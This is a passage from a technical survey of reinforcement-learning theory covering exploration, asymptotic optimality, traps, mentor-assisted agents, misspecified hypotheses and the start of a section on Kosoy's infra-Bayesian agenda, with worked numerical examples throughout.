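One form of Hutter's self-optimizing theorem, which compares values from the current history onwards, gives this reply some support. Leike calls this form a source of great confusion, because Hutter's 2005 book did not make clear which policy generates the histories. Suppose an exploring policy generates them, and some sequence of policies becomes optimal on those histories in every environment of the class. Then the Bayes-optimal policy also becomes optimal on those histories, but not necessarily on the histories it would have produced by itself. A Bayesian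 agent can therefore learn enough to act well if something else makes it explore.

The operator still has to decide when the agent should stop exploring. Leike considers an agent that seeks information until step t and then switches to the Bayes-optimal policy. If t is late enough, the agent does almost as well from then on as one that knows μ. But neither the agent nor the operator can check whether t is late enough, because they would have to compare the agent's value with the best value in μ, and neither knows μ.

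A prior's dogmatism can also be delayed until after a learning phase. Suppose the punishing environment copies ξ for the first million steps, whatever the agent does, and sends the agent to hell for any deviation from π after that. The operator's forced deviations all fall within the first million steps, when this environment and ξ make the same forecasts, so they leave the posterior unchanged. The calculation for ξ′ then applies as before once the operator stops forcing actions. For a learning phase of any length, some universal prior remains dogmatic afterwards. A learning phase can thus improve a prior that is already fairly good, but it cannot fix an arbitrary one.

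Forced deviations are also risky, because some of the actions the agent avoids may really be traps. If the operator forces it into a trap, the agent ends up like the lever agent in hell. To avoid this, the operator must already know which actions are safe to try.

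## 2011 to 2026: forcing exploration, and what it costs where mistakes are permanent

A designer can build exploration into the agent's own rule instead of relying on an operator. Since 2011, researchers have proved that several such agents eventually act well in very large classes of environments, including some where AIXI fails. But the same rules lead these agents into traps, so researchers later brought the operator back as a mentor the agent can ask for help.

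### How much optimality is possible

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) distinguished two standards of asymptotic optimality. The strong standard requires the gap between the agent's value and the best value still attainable to tend to 0 in every environment of a class. The weak standard requires only the gap's average over time to tend to 0, so the agent can keep making serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare.

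No deterministic policy meets the strong standard for the class of all deterministic computable environments. The proof resembles Orseau's. Suppose that going up always pays 1/2 and going down always pays 0. Long runs of downs lower the agent's value, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making them. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next 29 steps carry about a quarter of the discount weight, so after some step the agent never again goes down 29 times in a row. A second environment is the same except that 29 downs in a row after that step unlock a reward of 1 for every further down. The agent never discovers this, so its value is at most 1/2, while the best policy would get about 3/4.

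An agent can meet the weak standard with a fixed discount factor. Lattimore and Hutter's agent keeps a list of environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step t, it also has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of log t random actions. The share of time it spends on bursts shrinks toward zero, but the bursts never stop, and they eventually grow longer than any fixed window. The guarantee takes effect very slowly. With natural logarithms, bursts reach 29 steps only after about four trillion steps, and a random burst of that length has a 1 in 537 million chance of being all downs.

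An agent that looks far enough ahead cannot meet even the weak standard. If step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), half of the weight that the agent gives to its future at age t lies beyond age 2t. To rule out a late reward, it would repeatedly have to explore for as long as it had already existed, which would use up a fixed share of its time. A growing horizon helps the Bayes-optimal agent in an ergodic Markov decision process, where it can finish exploring, but in the class of all computable environments there may always be more to find.

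### Optimism

Sunehag and Hutter showed in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) that an agent does not need random bursts of exploration if the list of possible environments is finite. Their agent considers every environment that its observations have not contradicted, picks the one with the highest achievable value, and follows the best policy for it until an observation contradicts it. If the environments are deterministic and the true one is among them, the contradictions must end. From then on the agent acts optimally, because the environment it picked, even if it is not the true one, correctly predicts the rewards the agent receives and has a value at least as high as the true environment's.

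With N possible environments and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's value falls short of the best attainable value by more than 1% of the maximum on at most about 460N steps. That is about 4,600 steps for ten environments and 460 million for a million. A predictor with a million equally weighted deterministic hypotheses makes fewer than 20 wrong guesses, because each wrong guess eliminates at least half the remaining weight, but an agent's mistake may eliminate only one hypothesis. If only one of a million buttons gives a reward, and there is one hypothesis for each button, the agent may have to press nearly all of them to find it.

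The rule ignores the prior weights, so a badly weighted prior does not harm it. When environments are random, the agent drops any hypothesis under which the data are less than z times as probable as under the best-fitting hypothesis. With N environments, the chance that it ever drops the true hypothesis is at most z(N − 1), or 0.9% for ten environments and z = 0.001. If it never does, the gap eventually falls below any given threshold above zero and stays there.

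### Drawing from the posterior

On an infinite list, the contradictions may never end. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved that a Thompson sampler is asymptotically optimal for any countable class that contains the true environment. Their agent draws an environment, acts as if it were the true one for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Whenever it draws an environment that rewards 29 downs in a row, it therefore gives that environment a full trial.

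The expected gap to the best attainable value tends to 0, which Leike and colleagues call asymptotic optimality in mean. Large gaps may still occur forever, but their probability at any given step tends to 0. The proof relies on the agent's forecasts about its own policy becoming accurate. The agent keeps drawing every environment ρ that retains some weight and trying the best policy for it, so its forecasts cover those policies too. Eventually, the best policy for ρ and the best policy for the true environment μ must each earn nearly the same in ρ as in μ. In ρ, the best policy for ρ earns at least as much as the best policy for μ, so in μ it earns at least almost as much, and the agent loses little by acting on ρ.

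The dogmatic prior does not control this agent's behavior permanently. With ε = 0.01, about one draw in 101 is an environment other than the punishing one, and a single reward after the agent departs from the prescribed policy rules out the punishing environment.

### An agent that seeks information

Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof does not cover agents that act at random. If an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, its exploration rate tends to 0, but it never stops exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used random exploration to meet the strong standard in all computable environments, including random ones.

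Their agent, Inq, considers "expeditions" of every length m. An expedition is a plan for the next m steps that maximises the expected information gain, measured as the KL divergence between the posterior after the expedition and the posterior before it. Inq takes the next action of an expedition with probability proportional to this expected gain, capped at 1/(m²(m + 1)). Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

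If the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount of information to gain. An expedition that kept offering some fixed expected gain would keep a fixed chance of being completed, so Inq would complete it infinitely often and gain more information than is available. The expected gains from all expeditions therefore tend to 0. Inq then has little doubt about the outcome of any m-step plan, and its Bayes-optimal action is close to the best one. The argument covers only plans of a fixed length, so it requires a bounded horizon. Exploration can also be extremely slow, because Inq decides at every step whether to continue an expedition. It completes a ten-step expedition at most about once in 10³⁰ attempts, unless it has other reasons to take the same actions.

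### Recoverability

These results all compare the agent with the best policy from its current situation. Regret also counts the value that earlier mistakes have made unattainable. Leike and colleagues connect the two measures by assuming that the environment is recoverable. After any policy has acted for t steps, the best value still attainable may differ from the value the optimal policy would have at that time if it had acted from the start. In a recoverable environment, the expected difference tends to 0 as t grows. In the lever example, the environment where the lever leads to heaven is recoverable, because heaven remains one pull away however long the agent waits, but the environment where it leads to hell is not, because a single pull reduces the attainable value from 0.5 to 0.

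An asymptotically optimal agent does nearly as well as it can from its present position, and in a recoverable environment that position is nearly as good as any other. Its regret therefore grows more slowly than time, under mild conditions on the discount function. As with the self-optimizing theorem, ergodicity is enough only if the agent's horizon also grows. If the discount factor is 0.99 and recovering from a mistake takes 100 steps, those steps carry 63% of the discount weight.

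Leike notes that without recoverability, regret can grow in proportion to time even for the policy that is optimal under discounting. Suppose one gate leads to a reward of 1 per step for 100 steps and then 0 forever, while another leads to 0.5 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first gate is worth almost 1 and the second 0.5, so the optimal policy takes the first. After T steps, for T above 100, its total reward is 0.5T − 100 less than the second gate would have given.

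### How strongly the prior still matters

A badly weighted prior no longer prevents success in a recoverable environment, but it can greatly delay it. In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li studied bandit problems with two hypotheses. If the true hypothesis has a small prior weight p, Thompson sampling's worst-case regret over T steps is of order √(T/p).

Suppose T is 10,000 and p falls from 1/100 to 1/10,000. The limit on a predictor's total regret rises from 6.6 to 13.3 bits. Ignoring constants, the limit for Thompson sampling rises from 1,000 to 10,000, which is the maximum total reward over 10,000 steps.

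The next table gives the number of steps after which each learner's guaranteed average loss falls to 0.1 per step. The row for the Bayes-optimal agent uses the bound from Hutter's self-optimizing theorem and assumes that some policy comes within 1/√m of the optimum in every environment after m steps.

| Learner | Steps needed at weight w | w = 1/100 | w = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor (bits) | 10 log₂(1/w) | 66 | 200 |
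| Thompson sampler (reward) | 100/w | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Bayes-optimal agent (reward) | 100/w² | 1 million | 100 trillion |

The three bounds come from different settings, and the last is not known to be tight, so only the broad pattern matters. Over 10,000 steps, the bound of Simchowitz and colleagues is informative only for priors that differ by less than 1/20,000, so it does not help at this scale.

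### Curiosity and traps

In an environment that is not recoverable, added exploration can be worse than none. Suppose hell is the true environment and the lever agent's prior gives it a weight of 0.99. The Bayes-optimal agent stays with the safe lever and earns 0.5 forever. A Thompson sampler draws heaven about once in 100 draws and then pulls the risky lever, so its chance of avoiding the trap through 500 draws is 0.7%. Inq has the same chance of pulling the risky lever at every step, because the expected information from pulling it stays the same. The optimistic agent pulls it at once, because heaven offers the highest reward.

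All three then count as asymptotically optimal, as Aslanides warned. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this defect in their definition and think it is unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps.

In *Curiosity Killed the Cat* (2020), Cohen, Hutter and Catt proved that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will with probability 1 end up destroyed or incapacitated. A simplified version of the argument uses a single lever that always remains available. Suppose the agent had some chance of never pulling it. Another computable environment is identical until the first pull, which leads to heaven. The agent would have the same chance of missing heaven there, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. It must therefore pull the lever eventually, even if the lever is a trap.

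Exploring more slowly does not solve the problem. If the agent pulls the lever with probability 1/t at each step t from the second onwards, its chance of not having pulled it by step T is 1/T, which tends to 0. If it pulls with probability 1/t² instead, it has a 1/2 chance of never pulling the lever. For any schedule, the chance of avoiding hell when the lever leads there equals the chance of missing heaven when the lever leads to heaven instead.

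### What survival teaches

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) show in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* why experience can make an agent less likely to notice danger before it is too late. They define death as the end of all observations and actions, which for a reward-maximising agent is equivalent to a permanent reward of 0.

Suppose an environment kills the agent with probability 0.01 at each step, and the agent also considers a safe environment that gives the same observations but never kills. The agent survives each step with probability 0.99 in the first and 1 in the second, so each step it survives multiplies the odds on the risky environment by 0.99. After 1,000 steps, those odds have fallen by a factor of about 23,000. Only the agent's own death could raise them, and it cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of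 dying at the next step tends to 0, whatever the true chance.

The agent applies Bayes' rule correctly when it treats survival as evidence of safety. If many agents were each equally likely to start in the safe or the risky environment, nearly all those still alive after 1,000 steps would be in the safe one. But the longer an agent survives in the risky environment, the further its beliefs move from the truth. A predictor that watches other agents avoids this problem because the first death it sees rules out the safe environment.

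The effect also depends on what the agent does. If the only danger is a cliff and the agent never jumps, its observations are equally probable whether or not the jump would kill it, so it keeps its original belief that jumping might be fatal. An agent loses this caution by taking risks and surviving them, so exploration can weaken the beliefs that would have protected it.

### Asking a mentor

An agent that cannot safely test the lever can still learn from someone who knows what it does. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also from 2020, Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that collects its most probable environments until they make up a chosen share of the posterior. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across those environments. Such an agent would explore very little on its own, so it can hand control to a mentor at any step.

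In the limit, the agent's value is at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability that it hands over control tends to 0. If the chosen share is large enough, the agent also has a high probability of never causing a kind of event that has not happened before. This last guarantee requires an assumption about the agent's class of hypotheses.

Suppose the lever agent gives heaven a weight of 0.4 and hell 0.6, and considers enough environments to cover 95% of its posterior. It must then consider both, so the risky lever's worst-case value is 0 and the agent stays with the safe one. In heaven, a mentor who knows the environment is heaven pulls the risky lever, and the agent sees the result and follows. In hell, the mentor avoids the risky lever and the agent keeps its 0.5. The agent does well in both environments, which no agent can do without help. If the mentor in heaven doesn't know it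 is heaven and stays with the safe lever, the agent may stay there too, since it is only guaranteed to match the mentor.

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent meant to do better than its mentor, whom she calls an advisor. The agent has finitely many hypotheses, each a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. It uses Thompson sampling, with an added procedure that decides which actions to delegate. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take an optimal action with some minimum probability, but may otherwise perform poorly.

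An action that the advisor has taken in some state is therefore safe to try there, and the agent can work out for itself which of the safe actions is best. If the advisor takes the optimal action one time in ten, the agent has a 99% chance of seeing it within 44 delegations in that state. Kosoy's bound implies that the agent's average regret against the truly optimal policy goes to zero as its discount factor approaches 1, but the designer has to set the agent's parameters in advance for a particular discount factor.

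A mentor's time is limited, so an agent should ask for help only when it needs to. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes 2025 work with colleagues on an agent that asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar states. They assume that there is a measure of distance between states, and that what the agent learns in one state carries over to others, less reliably the further away they are. They call this local generalisation. Under this assumption and standard limits on the complexity of the policies to learn, they prove that regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than time. The result holds in any Markov decision process, even with traps and without resets. Regret here means the shortfall from the mentor's reward, so an agent with a poor mentor can have low regret and still perform poorly.

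An agent without a mentor may still have a safe fallback. In Liaw and Plaut's 2026 model, the agent sees a state at each step and either follows a policy it learned in training or abstains for a reward of 0. The trained policy does well in familiar states, and its reward cannot fall faster than a fixed rate as states become less familiar. If the policy earns 1 in a fully familiar state and loses at most 0.5 per unit of distance, the agent can follow it up to a distance of 2 without its reward falling below 0. The agent explores a region around the familiar states, and this region is larger when the agent has more time. Its regret against the optimal policy grows more slowly than time.

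Liaw and Plaut assume, however, that the states are independent draws from one distribution. The agent's actions then don't affect later states, so a mistake can cause a large loss but cannot trap the agent. Their theorem removes the need for a mentor in problems where mistakes cause large losses, but it doesn't solve the two-lever problem.

Plaut reports a 2025 experiment in which Bonagiri and colleagues tested abstaining in practice, giving 12 language models 144 simulated tasks that required software tools. Instructions that listed when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Another language model assigned the scores. The experiment included no prompt that urged caution without offering the option to quit, so the gain may come partly from the mention of safety.

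### Does a mentor only move the problem?

To a large extent, the mentor just supplies the knowledge that the prior lacked. Information about the lever that is not in the prior must come from somewhere else, so a mentor with the same prior as the lever agent would be of no use.

Still, relying on a mentor requires less foresight than putting the knowledge into the prior. A designer would have to foresee the traps and give the right weights to hypotheses about them. A mentor only has to act sensibly in the situations that arise, as a driver can without being able to list every way to crash. When the mentor acts, the agent is a predictor again, and a small weight on the true hypothesis, which could have kept the agent from ever learning by itself, does little harm. Suppose the agent has a list of hypotheses about how the mentor chooses actions, and the true one has a weight of one in a million.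 By dominance, the agent's total expected error in predicting the mentor's choices is at most 20 bits, no matter when it asks for help.

The objection is stronger against the rule for when to ask. Plaut's theorem relies on the assumption that the agent computes distances between states perfectly, which he calls unrealistic. If the agent's measure of similarity is wrong, a dangerous state can look familiar and the agent won't ask, so the wrong measure does the same harm as a wrong prior.

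Experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin, show that this difficulty arises in practice. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the experimenters placed the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. In 2026 work by Czempin and colleagues, which Plaut also describes, the agent could hand the rest of a level to a mentor. Several elaborate methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than choosing at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask the mentor.

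Two simple rules did best, with moderate success. Under one, the agent asked for help when its most probable action had a low probability. Under the other, it could ask at random on any step, so an agent that had wandered for a long time had probably already asked. Plaut points out that the second rule works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. Where the wrong goal is a trap, the agent would often ask too late.

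## 2012 to 2026: reinforcement learning when every hypothesis is false

Most of the guarantees for exploring agents assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. A predictor does not need this assumption, because dominance keeps its log loss close to that of its best hypothesis even if they are all false. The corresponding guarantee for an agent would be that it earns almost as much reward as the best policy that any of its hypotheses recommends. Theorists have proved versions of this, but they have to assume that the hypotheses are nearly right about every action the agent might take, and usually that the agent can start again after a mistake.

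### When the past decides the losses

Learning from expert advice requires seeing every expert's loss, but an agent sees only the loss of the action it took. If its actions do not affect later losses, it can make up for this by choosing at random. A standard algorithm, EXP3, divides each observed loss by the probability with which it chose that action, and counts the loss of every other action as 0. The division compensates for the rounds counted as 0, so the estimates are right on average. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) bounds EXP3's regret over T rounds with k actions by √(7Tk ln k). With 1,000 actions and a million rounds, this bound is 0.22 per round, whereas the bound for a learner that sees every expert's loss is below 0.002. The agent needs far more data, but its average regret still tends to 0.

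Losses that depend on earlier actions are a more serious obstacle. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and the agent's algorithm starts with A with some probability p of at least 1/2. The loss is 0 in the first round. In every later round, it is 1 if the agent started with A and 0 if it started with B, regardless of its later actions. The agent's expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1), which is at least (T − 1)/2, while an agent that always chose B would have no loss. If the algorithm is more likely to start with B, the same argument works with the two actions swapped. Arora and colleagues use this construction to prove that for every algorithm there is an environment in which its excess loss over repeating the best single action grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

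The usual definition of regret doesn't capture this failure. It compares the agent's loss in each round with the loss from a different action, keeping the agent's past actions fixed. After the first round both actions give the same loss, so the regret is zero. An agent can even keep its regret low by repeating an action that makes every choice in the next round give a loss of 1. Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret, which compares the agent's loss with the loss from another sequence of actions followed from the start. The two definitions agree for a weather forecaster, because forecasts don't change the weather.

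Policy regret can be small if losses depend only on the current action and the m actions before it. The agent can then repeat each action for a batch of rounds and treat the batch as a single round of EXP3. After the first m rounds of a batch, its losses are the same as if it had always taken that action. With two actions, m = 1, a million rounds and batches of 100, the policy regret is at most 0.041 per round. Such an environment is recoverable in a strong sense, since m rounds of good behaviour remove any mistake's effect on later losses.

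### How small errors grow

Many agents plan with a model, and even a nearly correct model can badly misjudge a policy. Suppose the model gets the rewards right, but for each state and action its probabilities for the next state are wrong by up to ε in total variation. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts by γ per step, so the total discounted reward from any state lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Write V(s) for the true total from state s under some fixed policy and V̂(s) for the total in the model, with next-state probabilities P and P̂. The current reward cancels, which leaves

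V̂(s) − V(s) = γ Σ P̂(s′)[V̂(s′) − V(s′)] + γ Σ [P̂(s′) − P(s′)]V(s′).

Let D be the largest gap between V̂ and V in any state. The first sum is at most D. The second is at most ε/(1 − γ), because the probabilities differ by at most ε on any event and V never exceeds 1/(1 − γ). So D ≤ γD + γε/(1 − γ), and therefore

D ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

For ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the model's estimate of a policy's value can be off by up to 9.9 out of a possible 100. Errors close to this bound can occur. Suppose a policy receives a reward of 1 per step, but each step carries a 0.001 chance of entering a state where the reward is 0 forever, and the model omits this risk. The policy's value is 100 under the model, but its true value is 91.0. If the agent looks ten times further ahead, with γ = 0.999, the value under the model is 1,000 and the true value is about 500.

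A predictor that sees each state before forecasting the next is never wrong by more than 0.001. The planner's error is larger because each forecast in a plan builds on the one before. A predictor that had to forecast equally far ahead would have the same problem.

Other agents estimate the value of each state directly and choose the action that looks best. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a bound on their loss, proved by Singh and Yee in 1994. If every estimate is within ε of the best attainable value, the agent loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, this is 198ε. The survey describes the bound as pessimistic but finite.

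### Planning on a false model

The bound of 9.9 holds for any fixed policy, but a planner picks the policy with the highest value in the model, which favours policies whose value the model overestimates. In the worst case, the model underestimates the best policy's value by 9.9 and overestimates the chosen policy's value by 9.9, so the agent gets 19.8 less than it would with the best policy.

Errors that average out to zero can still mislead a planner. Suppose one policy is worth 60 and the model values it correctly. A hundred others are each worth 50, and the model's errors about them are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate among the hundred is 62.5 on average, and with 90% probability at least one exceeds 60, so the planner chooses a worse policy and loses 10. If more data reduced the standard deviation to 2, the probability would fall to about 3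 in 100,000. Planners therefore tend to err by choosing policies they have rarely tried.

An agent whose prior includes the true hypothesis can correct such a mistake by trying the policy it overrates. If the prior is misspecified, correcting the estimate of one policy may make the estimate of another wrong. Esponda and Pouzo's seller, for example, overrates whichever of her two prices she isn't charging.

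The hypothesis that fits the data best can also be the wrong one to act on. Suppose an agent chooses between two roads each day. The short road is clear half the time and gives a reward of 1 if it is clear and 0 if it isn't, while the long road always gives 0.6. The agent also sees whether it rains, which happens on 70% of days and affects nothing else. One hypothesis assigns the correct probability to rain but a probability of 0.65 to the short road being clear. The other assigns the correct probability to the road being clear but a probability of 0.5 to rain.

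When the agent takes the short road, the first hypothesis has an expected error of 0.068 bits a day and the second 0.119 bits. On the long road, the first has no error. The posterior therefore concentrates on the first hypothesis, and the agent takes the short road forever and loses 0.1 a day. This is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The first hypothesis is better for a predictor scored on all its forecasts, but the agent would earn more by following the second.

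### One leaf in a million

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) showed in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that an agent may need far too much data to do well even if one of its hypotheses is nearly right about the value of every action. Their agent receives d numbers, called features, that describe each situation and action. Its hypotheses are linear functions of these features, and one of them gives every value to within a small error.

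In their hard example, the agent starts at the root of a tree and goes left or right at each level until it reaches a leaf. Exactly one leaf gives a reward of 1, and the others give 0. With 20 levels of choices, there are about a million leaves, and an agent that doesn't know which one has the reward must visit about 524,000 of them on average to find it.

The features do not shorten the agent's search for the paying leaf. With about 11,100 dimensions, a designer can choose a million vectors of length 1 that are nearly at right angles to one another, so that the product of any two lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Each leaf gets one of these vectors. One of the agent's hypotheses scores every leaf by the product of its vector with the paying leaf's vector, so the paying leaf scores 1 and every other leaf scores within 0.1 of its true reward of 0. But the designer can choose the vectors before anybody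 decides which leaf pays, so they carry no information about it. At this level of error, every 555 additional features allow twice as many leaves, so the search grows exponentially with the number of features.

A predictor does well on this tree. If it has to predict the rewards of randomly drawn leaves, it can always predict 0 and be wrong about once in a million leaves. Its score depends on its average error, but the agent needs to know which leaf has a reward other than 0.

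Du and colleagues point out that their agent knows the layout of the tree, so the difficulty does not come from learning how its actions work. They also prove an exponential lower bound for a case where a linear function of the features represents the optimal policy perfectly. An expert's demonstration makes that problem easy, which is another reason to give an agent a mentor.

Their result for models is compatible with the bound of γε/(1 − γ)² because the result allows an error of ε in the probability of each next state separately. Over a million possible states, such errors can add up to a completely wrong forecast. If the total variation error is small, as the derivation of the bound assumes, agents can learn from a reasonable amount of data.

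### How small the error must be

Two replies in the same year worked out when features help. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, observed that this depends on ε√d, the hypothesis's error times the square root of the number of features. The construction for a million leaves works only if ε√d is at least 10.5. If ε√d is at most 0.01, an agent can quickly find an action within 1/4 of the best. With 100 features and an error of 0.001, for example, it needs at most about 2,760 trials, however many actions there are. A few features that fit closely must carry information about the rewards, because uninformative features can fit closely only if there are a great many of them.

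*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) shows how many more trials an agent may need to guarantee a smaller loss. If the agent's best hypothesis is within ε of the truth for every action, the action it recommends is at most 2ε worse than the best one. The paper's lower bound shows that with 1,000 features and enough actions, an agent may need at least 18 trillion trials to guarantee a loss below 2ε. If it accepts a loss of 92ε, about 7,750 trials are enough.

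The method that needs fewer trials tests a small set of actions, chosen so that the features of every other action are combinations of theirs without large coefficients. The agent fits a linear function to the results. Each tested reward may differ from the best linear function by up to ε, but because the coefficients are limited, these errors grow by a factor of at most √(2d) in the estimate for any other action. In supervised learning, the learner forecasts the rewards of randomly drawn actions, and with enough data its typical error is of order ε, without the extra factor.

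Lattimore and colleagues extended the method to two wider problems. In a bandit with noisy rewards, the long-run loss is about ε√d per round, up to a logarithmic factor. In a decision process where the learner can request a sample from any state and action, the loss is of order ε√d/(1 − γ)². For 100 features and γ = 0.99 that is 100,000ε, so, ignoring constants, the guarantee is informative only for ε below 0.001. Lattimore and colleagues believe that no algorithm can avoid the factor 1/(1 − γ)².

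### Errors that do not compound

An agent that cannot request samples from a state of its choice has to reach the informative states itself. Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020) found a condition under which it can do so, in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*. In their setting, the agent starts again after each episode of H steps.

An agent plans backwards, computing the values at each step from its estimate of the values one step later. Each value is the reward plus the expected value of the best next action. The exact result may not be a linear function of the features, so the agent replaces it with the nearest linear function. The inherent Bellman error, I, is the largest error this replacement can cause, over all the linear functions the agent may start from. Each step back adds only a small error when I is small, but errors can grow exponentially with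 the number of steps when I is large.

Over K episodes with d features at each step, the regret of their algorithm is of order Hd√K + H√d·I·K. Averaged per episode, the first term shrinks toward zero as K grows, but a loss of about H√d·I remains. With 10 steps, 100 features and I = 0.001, that loss is 0.1 per episode, where the most an episode can be worth is 1. Zanette and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in general, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. They explain that the agent's forecasts can be badly wrong only for features unlike any it has seen, and that trying those features reveals the error. This works because each episode starts over. If the trial led into a permanent trap, the agent could not use what it had learned. They leave open how to run their algorithm efficiently.

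The agent needs to know roughly how wrong its hypotheses are. Many exploring agents add a bonus to the estimated value of unfamiliar actions and reduce it as data arrive. With a false model, the estimated value may never become accurate, so a bonus that shrinks too far can leave the agent confident in the wrong action. Lattimore and colleagues show that LinUCB, a popular bandit algorithm, can fail this way, and Zanette and colleagues fix it by adding a term for the model's error to the bonus. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) also uses a bonus large enough to cover both statistical uncertainty and the model's error.

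### Competing with a list of policies

Agnostic policy learning is a more direct counterpart to expert advice, and it uses neither models nor values. The agent has a list of policies, none of which has to be optimal, and must find one that does nearly as well as the best on the list.

One way to make the problem easier is to let the agent restart in a range of useful states. An older algorithm, policy search by dynamic programming, uses such restarts to choose the best rule for the last step, then for the step before it, and so on. It needs the list of policies to be complete, which roughly means that the list contains the best rule for the current step whatever rules the agent has chosen for later steps. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that without completeness the algorithm can fail even when the problem has only two steps and the list contains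 an optimal policy. In longer problems, the errors compound, and the amount of data the algorithm needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

No other algorithm avoids this difficulty in general. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs problems with H steps and a list of 2ᴴ policies. The restarts cover the states well, in that no policy on the list visits any state more than about six times as often as the restarts do. Even so, a deterministic algorithm that must return a policy from the list within 1/16 of the best needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with H. With expert advice, by contrast, a learner with 2⁵⁰ experts reaches an average regret of 1/16 after about 4,400 rounds, because its regret bound depends on the number of experts only through its logarithm.

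The ability to return to a state already visited would help. In a closely related example, the agent could then compare the rewards of different states at the last step, work out which states are alike, and work backwards from there. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* uses this observation to motivate an algorithm with richer access to the environment. Such access is realistic in a simulator, but an agent in the physical world can rarely return to an earlier state at will.

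### Where the limit lies in 2026

The limit for general linear features has changed little since 2019. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (2024) states that a loss of order ε√d is achievable with a moderate amount of data, but that a smaller loss requires an exponential amount. Recent progress has come from assuming additional structure.

Lattimore and colleagues had been only "modestly optimistic" that sparse problems, in which only a few features matter, would be easier. But the 2024 paper credits Dong and Yang with showing that if only s of the d features matter, an agent can reduce its loss to order ε with about (d/ε)ˢ samples. For 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of a million samples if two features matter, and 10¹⁵ if five do. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) gives the background to this question.

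Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, studied agents that estimate an action's reward from the rewards of similar actions. Such agents in effect use infinitely many features, and earlier guarantees multiplied ε by a factor that could keep growing as data arrived. They split the range of actions into regions and fit each separately, so that an error in one does not distort estimates in another. The lasting loss is then of order ε per round, up to logarithmic factors, which is close to the 2ε an agent would lose by following its best hypothesis. The result requires rewards to meet a technical condition on how smoothly they vary between similar actions.

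An agent is also more like a predictor when its actions do not affect the uncertain part of its environment. A farmer, for example, learns about the weather whatever she plants, because her choices do not change it. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that an agent does not need deliberate exploration in such problems. Misspecification adds a loss per episode proportional to the inherent Bellman error, which the paper describes as unavoidable in general.

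### With no limit on the error

All these positive results assume a limit on how wrong the hypotheses are, or some other known structure. An agent in the real world may have neither. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy writes that when no hypothesis is true, the theory of prediction is rich but the theory of reinforcement learning is much less developed, and cites Zanette and colleagues among the few reinforcement learning results.

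An agent can do well under every hypothesis in a large class and still do badly outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent with two actions, one of which always gives a higher loss. The agent takes this worse action for as long as its observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, and the better action forever after the pattern first breaks. If its hypotheses are all bandits, in which each observation depends only on the current action, this policy has very low regret under every one of them. Fair coin flips, for example, break the pattern after two steps on average. But if the real observations alternate forever, the agent always takes the worse action. Adding hypotheses that can produce this pattern does not solve the problem, because a policy based on a more complicated pattern can fail in the same way.

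That policy is contrived, and a Bayes-optimal agent might avoid it, but such an agent can fail in another way. Suppose its observations spell out a message in Morse code, promising a long run of good observations if it keeps taking a low-reward action until a certain turn. The agent complies, the promised observations never come, and a new message makes another promise. The agent may keep complying if its prior gives such messages a reasonable probability only under hypotheses in which they are true. Each broken promise then rules out one hypothesis, and the next message makes another probable. None of these hypotheses contains a permanent trap, and the agent would learn to act well if any of them were true. In the real environment, which is not among them, it may take the low-reward action for a large part of its expected lifetime. The same essay considers this less likely under Solomonoff's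 prior, because a hypothesis in which the agent receives the reward for doing the opposite should have a similar weight.

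## 2018 to 2026: Kosoy's diagnosis and the infra-Bayesian response

Vanessa Kosoy has built a research programme around learners that must act even though none of their hypotheses is true. Her learning-theoretic agenda aims for a general mathematical theory of agents that would let designers prove in advance how an AI system will behave. The agenda addresses misspecified priors with infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alex Appel. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

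### Predictors lose their guarantees too

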